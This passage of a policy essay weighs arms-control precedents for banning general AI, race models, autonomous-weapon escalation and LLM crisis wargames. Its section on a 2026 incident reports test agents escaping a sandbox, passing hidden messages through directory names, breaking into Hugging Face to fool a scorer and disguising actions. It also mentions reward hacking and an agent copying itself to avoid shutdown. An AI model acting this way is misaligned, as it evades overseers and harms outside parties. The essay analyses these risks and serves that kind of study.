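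Warhead numbers grew quickly. In June 1972 a White House official put the American total at about 5,900 on the 1,710 missiles the agreement allowed, more than three per missile, and the Soviet total at about 3,700. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, takes these figures from a letter to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Some American analysts expected it to have 14,000 on land by the mid-1980s, but that estimate was far too high. In 1990 it had about 6,600, still several times its number of launchers.

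### Whether the launcher freeze caused the warhead race

The freeze may not have pushed both sides into MIRVs. Henry Kissinger, who ran the negotiations for President Nixon, writes in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that President Johnson had already decided to go ahead with MIRVs and that the Nixon administration made the decision irrevocable. He adds that the launcher totals matched the forces the Pentagon had chosen long before.

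The dates support him. Johnson authorized the program in January 1965, more than seven years before the agreement, and the first flight test took place in August 1968. American launcher numbers had not risen since 1967, as Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* notes. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a briefing paper from the month of the signing, says the United States had "no ongoing program but MIRV" when it negotiated the offensive limits. Because the United States had no launcher program at the time, the freeze on launchers cannot have diverted it from one.

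The freeze's effect on the Soviet Union is less clear. It may have sped up the Soviet MIRV program, but it is unlikely to have caused it. Moscow had been adding launchers rapidly, and once it had to stop, putting more warheads on each missile became the obvious way to expand its arsenal. But the CIA had seen signs of a Soviet MIRV program by 1969, and the Soviet Union was very unlikely to have let the United States remain the only country with such a weapon.

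Kissinger is less convincing on why nobody banned MIRVs. He says the Soviets ignored American hints to raise the subject, but Kieninger's documents show that Nixon did not let his delegation raise it in the opening talks of 1969. In April 1970 the White House proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, but it demanded on-site inspections that it expected Moscow to refuse, and it left production legal. The Soviet reply was just as lopsided, since it would have banned production and deployment but allowed the tests that Soviet engineers still needed. Smith had proposed stopping everything at once, including missile defenses. Nixon forbade him to offer this, so we can't know whether Moscow would have agreed.

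There was little time to agree on a ban on MIRVs. Satellites and radar could detect flight tests, but once a missile was in its silo, no outsider could tell how many warheads it carried. The talks were due to begin in the fall of 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them. During the year's delay, the United States developed MIRVs it could deploy, five years ahead of the Soviet Union, according to the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*. American testing was complete by the summer of 1970, and a ban on tests would then have left only the United States with a working weapon.

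By 1973 Kissinger wanted to limit MIRVs. In a *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, he told Nixon that a total freeze would stop the United States at 350 land-based and 416 submarine missiles with MIRVs and bar the Soviet Union from having any. He recognized that this was one-sided, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev rejected a similar proposal that May. In private, Kissinger said that equal numbers of MIRVs would make it "a first strike world again". In 1974 the two governments tentatively agreed to a ceiling of 1,320 missiles with MIRVs each, far more than either had when the talks began.

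Kissinger later told reporters that he wished he had thought harder about a world full of MIRVs in 1969 and 1970. Arms Control Wonk (2016) says such regrets lack candor, because everyone involved in the decision knew that warhead numbers would rise sharply. Arms Control Wonk (2009) quotes Kissinger's 1979 Senate testimony that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs.

SALT I therefore made the world a little safer at best. It stopped the Soviet launcher buildup, and the accompanying agreement on missile defense removed the main official reason for MIRVs, which was to overwhelm such defenses. The Americans deployed MIRVs anyway. SALT I's main fault was leaving the more dangerous race, the one in MIRVs, unrestricted while there was still a chance to stop it.

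### Lessons for the four conditions

The first condition is that the area an agreement closes to competition must be more dangerous than the area it leaves open. Atmospheric testing clearly meets this condition for public health, and battleships probably met it in 1922. SALT I did not meet it, which fits Schelling's complaint that negotiators cared more about the number of weapons than about their character. They froze launchers partly because they could count them, and a compute limit appeals for the same reason. The case for such a limit has to rest on the danger of general AI, not on how easily compute can be counted. Aircraft carriers add a reason for caution, since experts may misjudge a young technology.

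SALT I gives some reassurance that a ban can meet the second condition, which is that it must not add more danger in the open area than it removes. Most of the warhead race would have happened without the agreement, and the same may be true of drones and hacking tools, which armies already buy. The heavy cruisers are a better example of a treaty diverting competition, and they suggest that competitors can end up building to a ceiling, such as a compute limit.

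The third condition, how long a ban holds, seems to depend on what the parties can still get without breaking it. The test ban outlasted the Cold War, but the naval limits failed once Japan decided that they kept it weak. Smith also said in 1969 that the more weapons an agreement restricts, the sooner suspicious activity stands out, because any change is a warning. A ban on general AI that exempted military work would lose some of that advantage, since a secret project could pass for a permitted one. Inspection would help, but governments dislike it even when they demand it of others. John McCloy, a veteran adviser, recalled at the same meeting that American officials had pressed Moscow for inspections for years and then were reluctant to accept them at home.

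The fourth condition is that competition in the open area must not undermine the ban, and the earlier cases differ on this. Underground tests replaced atmospheric ones, but Japan built cruisers that could be converted into ships it could not legally have. Narrow military AI would support a ban on general AI if it gave armies most of what they wanted, but would weaken the ban if the same chips, engineers and software could quickly produce a general agent.

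SALT I also shows that timing matters, which the four conditions don't cover. Negotiators who plan to ban general AI first and deal with autonomous weapons later may find, as the Americans did with MIRVs, that the weapons have become impossible to count and that the side with the lead no longer wants to give them up.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Governments could see what they were limiting. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés could watch, an atmospheric test spread debris across the world, and a missile silo showed up in satellite photographs. A trained model is a file that someone can copy in minutes. Warheads hidden inside a missile are a closer parallel, and negotiators failed to limit them. The data centers and chips that the MIRI draft would monitor are easier to find, but counting them does not show what a model can do.

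The naval limits also stayed meaningful for longer than a limit on AI compute would. Engineers improved ships between 1922 and 1936, but people still knew roughly what a 35,000-ton battleship could do. If AI algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, then after five years a fixed compute limit would allow systems that would have needed about 240 times as much compute at the start.

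Most importantly, no ship, test or missile that the three treaties permitted could improve itself or help to invent a banned weapon. An AI system that writes software or designs chips might speed up work on the next AI system, including a banned one, even if its owner built it for a narrow military purpose.

One difference favors a ban on AI. Battleships and MIRVs served the governments that owned them, so each side gave up something useful when it accepted a limit. Governments that agreed with Aguirre that superintelligence would take power from its owner would have a reason to obey the ban even if their rivals cheated. No navy had such a reason in 1922. Governments that expected to stay in control would see superintelligence much as Nixon saw MIRVs.

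## How racing toward general agents could end in loss of control

Banning general AI while leaving drones and hacking open makes sense only if general agents are the more dangerous thing to race for. The ban's supporters mainly fear loss of control, and their argument has four premises:

1. A general agent may acquire aims its makers did not intend.
2. A capable agent with such aims could resist correction.
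3. Rivalry leaves developers less time to find and fix the problem.
4. The failure might be irreversible.

If all four hold, a race toward general agents could end in permanent loss of control, whichever country won. This version of the argument combines points from two works. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree with one another about how dangerous a race would be, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, is the most pessimistic.

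### Why an agent might not obey

Developers train an agent's aims indirectly, by rewarding some kinds of behavior and hoping the agent learns what they had in mind. According to Katzke and Futerman, developers may reward the wrong thing, or they may reward the right thing and the agent may still learn something else. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes an old example from a boat-racing game, in which an agent learned to hit the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. Brundage thinks that building systems that know what people want is getting easier, but that making them care about it is harder. AI coding systems, for instance, sometimes produce work they expect a person to accept even though it doesn't solve the problem.

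An agent with the wrong aim could resist correction without hating anyone, because being switched off would probably hinder that aim. In Brundage's example, an agent built to advance mathematics might copy itself out of its developer's network so that nobody could interrupt its work. Experts disagree about how hard this would be to prevent, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

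The evidence on rivalry comes from companies. Around 2023, AI developers sometimes held a finished model for many months before releasing it. By 2025, they typically reported outside tests lasting a few days to a few weeks. Brundage argues that developers' improved testing does not fully explain this change, because if it did, they would also be fixing more known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. He also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do.

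The premise that loss of control would be irreversible is the hardest to test, because people can usually investigate an accident and repair the damage. Whether it holds depends on how capable agents become. An agent that could defeat national armies could prevent the investigation and repair, but a weaker one might escape and cause a great deal of harm before somebody shut it down.

Only the third premise depends on rivalry, so slowing the race would reduce the danger without ending it. A ban would remove most of the danger while the ban lasted.

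### A model of corner-cutting

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows mathematically how competition can lead careful people to take large risks. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

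A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Skill mostly decides the race when *μ* is large, but a weak team can win by cutting corners if *μ* is small.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But each team wins with probability 1/*n*, and when this one wins, it now has an extra chance *ε* of causing a disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

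*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

At this point no team can do better by changing only its own choice, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* and *e* both set to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each chooses one fifth, and the chance rises to 80 percent.

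The risk also depends on what the teams know. These are the chances of disaster when *μ* is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When every team knows every other team's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows. If its lead is 0.1 and *e* is 1, its safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. Teams that don't know how close the race is have less reason to take such a risk.

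More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

Nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for a real race, so these percentages are not forecasts. The teams in the model also choose only how carefully to race, not whether to race. Still, the model suggests that if a ban relying on inspection collapsed, both sides might race more recklessly than if they had known nothing, because the inspections would have revealed roughly how close each side was to a general agent. But secrecy makes trust and agreement harder to build in the first place, as Armstrong and colleagues note.

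### Why winning might not be worth it

The usual case for racing is that superintelligence would let its first owner defeat any other state, so the United States must build it before China does. Katzke and Futerman accept that premise for the sake of argument, and also assume that governments understand the stakes and care most about survival. They argue that anyone who believes all this should not want a race.

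If an American project was about to make China's nuclear weapons useless, the Chinese government would expect this and might attack the data centers before the project was finished. The United States could hardly hide something so large, and its lead would shrink if Chinese spies could steal the results. China might not attack if it expected to win the race, but then the race would be close and neither side would have time to spare for safety.

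Loss of control is also more likely if AI can give one country a decisive advantage. If AI improved gradually, rivals could catch up or intervene before anyone became dominant. A decisive lead would therefore probably require very fast improvement, perhaps because AI systems had taken over AI research, and methods for controlling one generation might not work on the next. Losing control would also do more damage, because the system could beat every army. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country, so a race the American government entered to protect democracy could end up destroying it.

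Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is the better choice if:

10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/9

Holding back would therefore be the better choice for a government that saw slightly more than an 11 percent chance of its rival doing the same, so inspections could be far from perfect. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 50 percent, and if it were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. The result depends on how bad governments think winning would be. Leaders who were confident that they could control superintelligence might value winning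 at more than 10.

Katzke and Futerman also give a case in which a rational government builds superintelligence despite the danger. The government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it otherwise, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad. Inspections would therefore change its mind if they brought its estimate for China below 10 percent.

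They come close to proposing channeling. They think a treaty covering all AI is infeasible, partly because the same general-purpose systems have military and civilian uses, so they would limit only the most advanced general-purpose projects. Drones, automated hacking and systems that could help design biological weapons might come under separate agreements. They do not claim that competition in these areas would be safe. Their argument barely applies to a government that wants general agents for modest military gains, since such a government was never counting on a decisive advantage.

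### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be used that way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

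OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but it let them install software from a shared store. Agents that were stuck found they could leave messages there by creating directories and using the messages as names. They also found a way to reach the internet through the store. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

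METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool the scoring program, whereas Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for answers to the test. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

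The breach is good evidence that agents can acquire aims nobody intended. OpenAI found that one of its training runs had rewarded increasingly complex cheating, which may have taught the main model to cheat in the test. Some agents abandoned their own tasks to work for the group, and METR found others that risked failing so that the group could learn. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment but joined in anyway, although some refused.

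There is less evidence that the agents resisted correction. They disguised actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, but the disguises it saw were small tests, and the reasoning it read was about fooling the scorer, not people. The agents spent more than a week doing things OpenAI did not want, largely because the people responsible for security had not understood what was happening. Another team had seen messages and forbidden internet access in late May. Once OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, it quarantined the main model's weights. People could still correct the system when they tried, so this was not loss of control in the sense used here, let alone a permanent one.

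OpenAI ran the test without many of the protections it uses for customers. It found that ChatGPT's normal setup could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may work less well in a different one.

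METR's investigation had limits. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove confidential material from the report. There was so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also did not examine whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse in other circumstances, the question that matters most for judging the risk of a permanent loss of control. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one investigator, writing in a personal capacity, calls the breach a major warning shot that might be the last.

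Later events fit the same pattern. In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its developers authorized. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had already rated the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on the company's scale. OpenAI assigned that rating itself, and it covers how much damage a model could do by hacking, not whether it would disobey.

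Nobody has shown that competition caused the breach. OpenAI delayed its most advanced training afterwards, at what it calls significant cost, so a company in a fierce race can still slow down after a scare. The breach also poses a problem for channeling, because the general agents involved were practicing cyber offense, which channeling would permit. A military laboratory that used similar agents for hacking would face much the same problem.

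### Faster or slower

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks a quick race could be safer than a slow one. In her chapter of the RAND collection, she argues that states are most likely to stumble into war while general AI is still being developed and nobody knows how far a rival has got. She compares this period to the early Cold War, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once general AI arrived, governments might make fewer mistakes because they could use it to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

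Kreps assumes moderate transparency, meaning governments and leading companies can see signs such as test results and the amount of computing behind a model. She admits that a state could lose out if it opened up while its rival stayed secret. She also expects full general AI to take another 15 to 30 years. Most importantly, she is writing about war between states, and she considers AI errors that might lead to escalation but not an agent that resists correction. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams usually become less careful when they know more about their rivals. This could be consistent with Kreps's argument, since transparency might prevent wars while encouraging developers to take less care.

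Brundage expects much faster progress and thinks the speed is itself the problem. He predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Companies would then have little time to test their systems, while armies would feel they could not afford to wait. He fears four kinds of crisis:

- a war that automated systems start before people can intervene;
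- an attack by a state that thinks its rival's AI is about to make its defenses useless;
- terrorists or criminals using AI for biological or cyber attacks;
- a loss of control.

Brundage wants common standards for safety and security, inspections to check compliance, and rewards and penalties to keep countries participating. For example, a country that broke the rules might lose access to advanced chips. He thinks the United States and China could agree on human oversight, since neither has an interest in the other losing control of its AI. These measures would make competition over general AI less reckless without banning it. If they worked, they would weaken the case for channeling, because a ban would replace a safer race than today's. But governments would have to trust that developers knew how to build safe general agents, and Brundage himself says nobody yet has a complete solution.

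### How much general AI would change the nuclear balance

James Fearon, another political scientist in the same collection, doubts that general AI would give anyone a decisive military advantage. To gain one, a state would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defense against them. Thousands of things would have to go right in an operation that nobody could fully test beforehand. The rival could respond by using decoys, hiding its submarines better or smuggling weapons into the attacker's country. A state with much better AI would still risk losing cities if it invaded a nuclear power.

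If Fearon is right, governments have much less reason to race or to attack a rival's AI program. A ban on general AI would also be easier for them to accept, because they would be giving up less. His view weakens the assumption that Katzke and Futerman borrow from advocates of racing, but it does little to address the fear of losing control. An agent might cause a catastrophe even if it couldn't disarm a nuclear power, and Fearon says he has no considered views on AI systems that act with their own agency. He worries more that general AI would help small groups make biological and chemical weapons, which is another reason to restrict it.

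### Expert estimates

Fearon also warns that forecasts of military events are hard to assess without real cases to test them against. The same is true of estimates of the chance that AI will permanently escape human control. This has never happened, so any estimate depends heavily on judgment.

The largest survey of researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), illustrates the difficulty. It reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The survey ran in late 2023, well before the Hugging Face breach, and about 15 percent of those invited took part. One group gave a median probability of 5 percent to future AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another group, asked about that outcome from only one cause, human inability to control future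 advanced AI systems, gave a median of 10 percent. The second outcome is included in the first, so it cannot be more likely. The groups contained different people, but a twofold difference in the wrong direction suggests that the wording affected the answers a good deal.

Such figures show that many people who build AI consider a permanent catastrophe possible, but a government cannot tell from them whether the risk is 2 percent or 20 percent. It could still reasonably want to avoid even a small chance of such a catastrophe.

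## Autonomous weapons: accidents and escalation at machine speed

A government that gave up general agents to avoid even a small chance of catastrophe could still build as many autonomous weapons as it liked. These weapons might attack the wrong targets, or the weapons of two rivals might react to one another and start a battle that neither government wanted. Leaders might also go to war more readily if they could send machines instead of soldiers. A remedy for one of these dangers may not reduce the others.

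### Accidents with a single system

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. The battery's computer had classified the plane as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the signal that should have identified it as friendly did not get through. The soldiers had very little time to question the computer's classification. In early April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot.

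The Patriot is a very narrow system that only tracks objects in the sky and fires missiles at them. Soldiers approved the launch that shot down the Tornado, so requiring human approval did not prevent the accident. Someone with a few seconds to decide and no other information will usually accept the computer's answer.

A weapon that learns from examples can fail in less obvious ways than the Patriots of 2003, which followed rules that engineers had written. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how performance can drop sharply when conditions differ from the training data, even in ways a person would think irrelevant. A model that learned to recognize vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert. If an army trains a weapon on many landscapes but then repeatedly tests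 and adjusts it only in Europe, the weapon may get worse in the tropics without anyone noticing.

Copies of the same software also share its faults. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which began sending unwanted orders. The firm made about four million trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. At one point its staff removed the new software from the seven working servers, which made things worse. No rival's algorithm triggered the failure, and an army that sent a faulty update to 10,000 drones could likewise have an accident on the scale of a battle without any enemy action.

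Better testing would help only if commanders paid attention to the results. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a war game in which 48 teams, made up of 214 national security experts, faced a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Some teams were told that a new AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, and the level of crew training also varied. Neither accuracy nor training had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended. In the second half of the game, the weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. The teams' response depended on whether China seemed to want to escalate. An accident is much more dangerous if the other side responds to it, particularly if its weapons respond before its leaders know what happened.

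### From an ambiguous contact to a flash war

Inadvertent escalation happens when a conflict grows though neither side decided it should. In a flash war, automated systems drive that escalation by reacting to one another faster than people can intervene. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. His article *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) compares a flash war to sudden crashes in computerized stock markets. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* notes that many other writers share the worry. But no flash war has happened, so the argument rests on a series of plausible steps.

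Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with armed drone boats, supported by drones overhead and missile batteries on shore.

1. One navy's boat swerves toward a boat from the other, perhaps to avoid a fishing vessel. The second boat's software saw few such maneuvers in training and classifies this one as an attack.
2. An officer would need longer to decide than the first boat needs to arrive, so the second navy has set its boats to fire in self-defense. The boat fires and sinks the intruder.
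3. The first navy's network registers the loss and the position of the attacker. Other boats nearby return fire under their own self-defense rules, and the drones overhead send new targets to the batteries on shore.
4. Officers on both sides learn that a battle is under way. Each navy's records show that its own weapons only defended themselves.

A careful officer might have approved every one of these settings. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a similar case in which a weapon patrolling a border mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. Scharre told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that a commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves but not to start a war. Soldiers will do their best to follow that vague instruction, but he doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences the same way.

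A simple model shows when such an exchange would grow. Let *r* be the average number of automated attacks that each attack provokes. If *r* is less than 1, the exchange dies out, and the expected total, counting the first attack, is:

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

That comes to two attacks if *r* is 0.5 and ten if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1.2, the tenth round of replies consists of about six attacks, and the numbers keep rising until somebody intervenes or the weapons run out. Nobody has measured *r* for real weapons. Its value depends on both sides' software, and an army can test only its own.

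### Stock markets and battlefields

On May 6, 2010, a large investor's program began selling futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 index. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, mostly to one another. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended with only about 200 more than they had at the start. At its lowest point that afternoon, the Dow Jones index was down more than 9 percent. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* puts the losses at about $1 trillion and adds that human investors deepened the crash by selling their own shares when they saw prices falling.

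The exchange in Chicago then automatically halted trading in the futures contract for five seconds. Prices started to recover, and most of the losses were gone within half an hour. Regulators later introduced pauses for individual stocks. After Knight's accident, the New York Stock Exchange canceled some of the trades.

Rivals at war have no equivalent of a stock exchange that can halt everyone at once, and Scharre points out that there is no way to call a timeout. Nobody can undo a missile strike, either. CNAS (2021) warns that if fighting became too fast for people to follow, they might struggle both to contain the war and to end it.

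The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a treaty in which governments would agree on a measure of escalation, based perhaps on the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons. If this measure rose too fast, every side's AI weapons would pause or scale back their attacks, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening. The Center admits that an aggressor might stay just below the threshold and that defenders might lose some ground, but thinks keeping a skirmish small is worth those risks.

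Trust seems a bigger obstacle. Each army would have to believe that its enemy's weapons would stop too, and an army that had secretly disabled its own pause could attack as soon as the enemy's weapons stopped. Inspectors could not tell from the software whether a weapon would pause. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no method yet exists for verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

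Physical weapons have limits that trading programs lack. An order to sell shares costs almost nothing and arrives in a fraction of a second, while a drone flying at 150 kilometers an hour needs twenty minutes to cover 50 kilometers. Ten rounds of replies at that pace would take more than three hours, which would give the two defense ministers time to talk. Drone boats also run out of missiles and need reloading. The fastest fighting would therefore probably involve weapons already within range of one another, and it would slow down once they had fired. These limits are less reassuring for supersonic missiles, which cover 50 kilometers in about a minute, and they do not apply to cyberattacks.

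Between nuclear powers, a few minutes of automated fighting could destroy radars or ships that help protect a second-strike force. People would then have time to think, but that is less reassuring when they are deciding whether they are about to lose their deterrent.

### RAND's wargame and the cost of starting a war

In 2020, the American research institute RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which includes a wargame set in a future East Asia full of autonomous systems. The players represented China, the United States and American allies. One of RAND's main findings is that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

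The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organization, describes the moves in the game. On its AI's advice, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then used submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank a cargo ship that had nobody aboard. Japan and the United States sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, and China shot them down. The allies responded by sinking a Chinese submarine with its crew, the first deaths in the game. China fired missiles at the allied fleets near the Senkaku Islands, which took casualties and withdrew, and China declared victory. The American players said that if the game had continued, they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers.

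This sequence looks little like a flash war, since the players had time to think between moves. But they misread one another, and they made the mistake of treating attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft as minor. That mistake illustrates how machines might make it politically easier to start a war. China could begin with targets whose loss would upset few people, and the allies had to decide at what point the attacks warranted a response.

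RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. The United States and Japan were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. But the more cautious side lost the initiative, so an army that cared mainly about winning might reject the safer arrangement. RAND also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones.

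A single game with one group of players can't show how often any of this would happen. Losing machines instead of people may also help prevent a war. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard. Because no one dies when an uncrewed machine is destroyed, one government may be more willing to shoot it down and the other more willing not to retaliate. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much the two governments want to avoid a war, as Jervis would expect. If Scharre is right that people will still have to suffer and die before wars end, machines could make wars easier to start without making them much easier to end.

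### Language models in simulated crises

Several research groups have asked language models to handle international crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), the earliest prominent study, tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, a single model ran eight imaginary nations, which chose among 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack, over 14 simulated days. The simulations began with a neutral scenario, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated unpredictably. They tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models are now several generations old, and one had not received the usual training to make it safe and helpful.

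Lamparth and colleagues ran their Taiwan game with three OpenAI models as well as with experts. Out of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, while the newer GPT-4o matched them on only nine. The models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but the two newer models also chose more often to let the AI weapon select targets. Whether the researchers described the imaginary players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

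Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a much longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

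| Model | Threatened or signaled nuclear use | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are consistent with 14 appearances per model, counting both sides when a model played itself, so one game changes a figure by seven points. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident turned a smaller nuclear action or a final warning into a full attack. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions of some kind, but no model chose one. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

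Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in all of those with one. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. He may also have encouraged aggression by giving one of the two leaders a reputation for unpredictability and by having every game end with a winner.

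*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the newest and largest study, found far less of it. The study gave eight models single questions instead of a long contest. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the countries and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for the Chinese model ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, also Chinese. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats. Gemini recommended no escalation in 58 percent of its answers, more than any other model, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 percent.

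The models were also inconsistent. Asked each escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time to only 43 percent of them. This is partly due to a setting that leaves some randomness in each answer, and the researchers also shuffled the options. But it is hard to rely on an adviser whose recommendation on nuclear weapons changes when someone asks again. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues warn that this might be a sensible response to North Korea's position, and their design cannot show whether it is.

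*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reports a third kind of test, in which models facing geopolitical choices could negotiate, match the opponent or escalate. They escalated in one of more than 700 decisions. Results this far apart reflect the games as much as the models, so none of the percentages is a reliable estimate of the chance that an AI adviser would start a war.

All these studies tested general models. A drone's guidance software cannot choose between a concession and a nuclear threat, so the results are not evidence about flash wars between narrow weapons. They matter if armies use general models as advisers. The MIRI draft would let existing models go on running, so a government could legally use any of the models in these studies to advise its commanders.

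### Reasons to tolerate autonomous weapons

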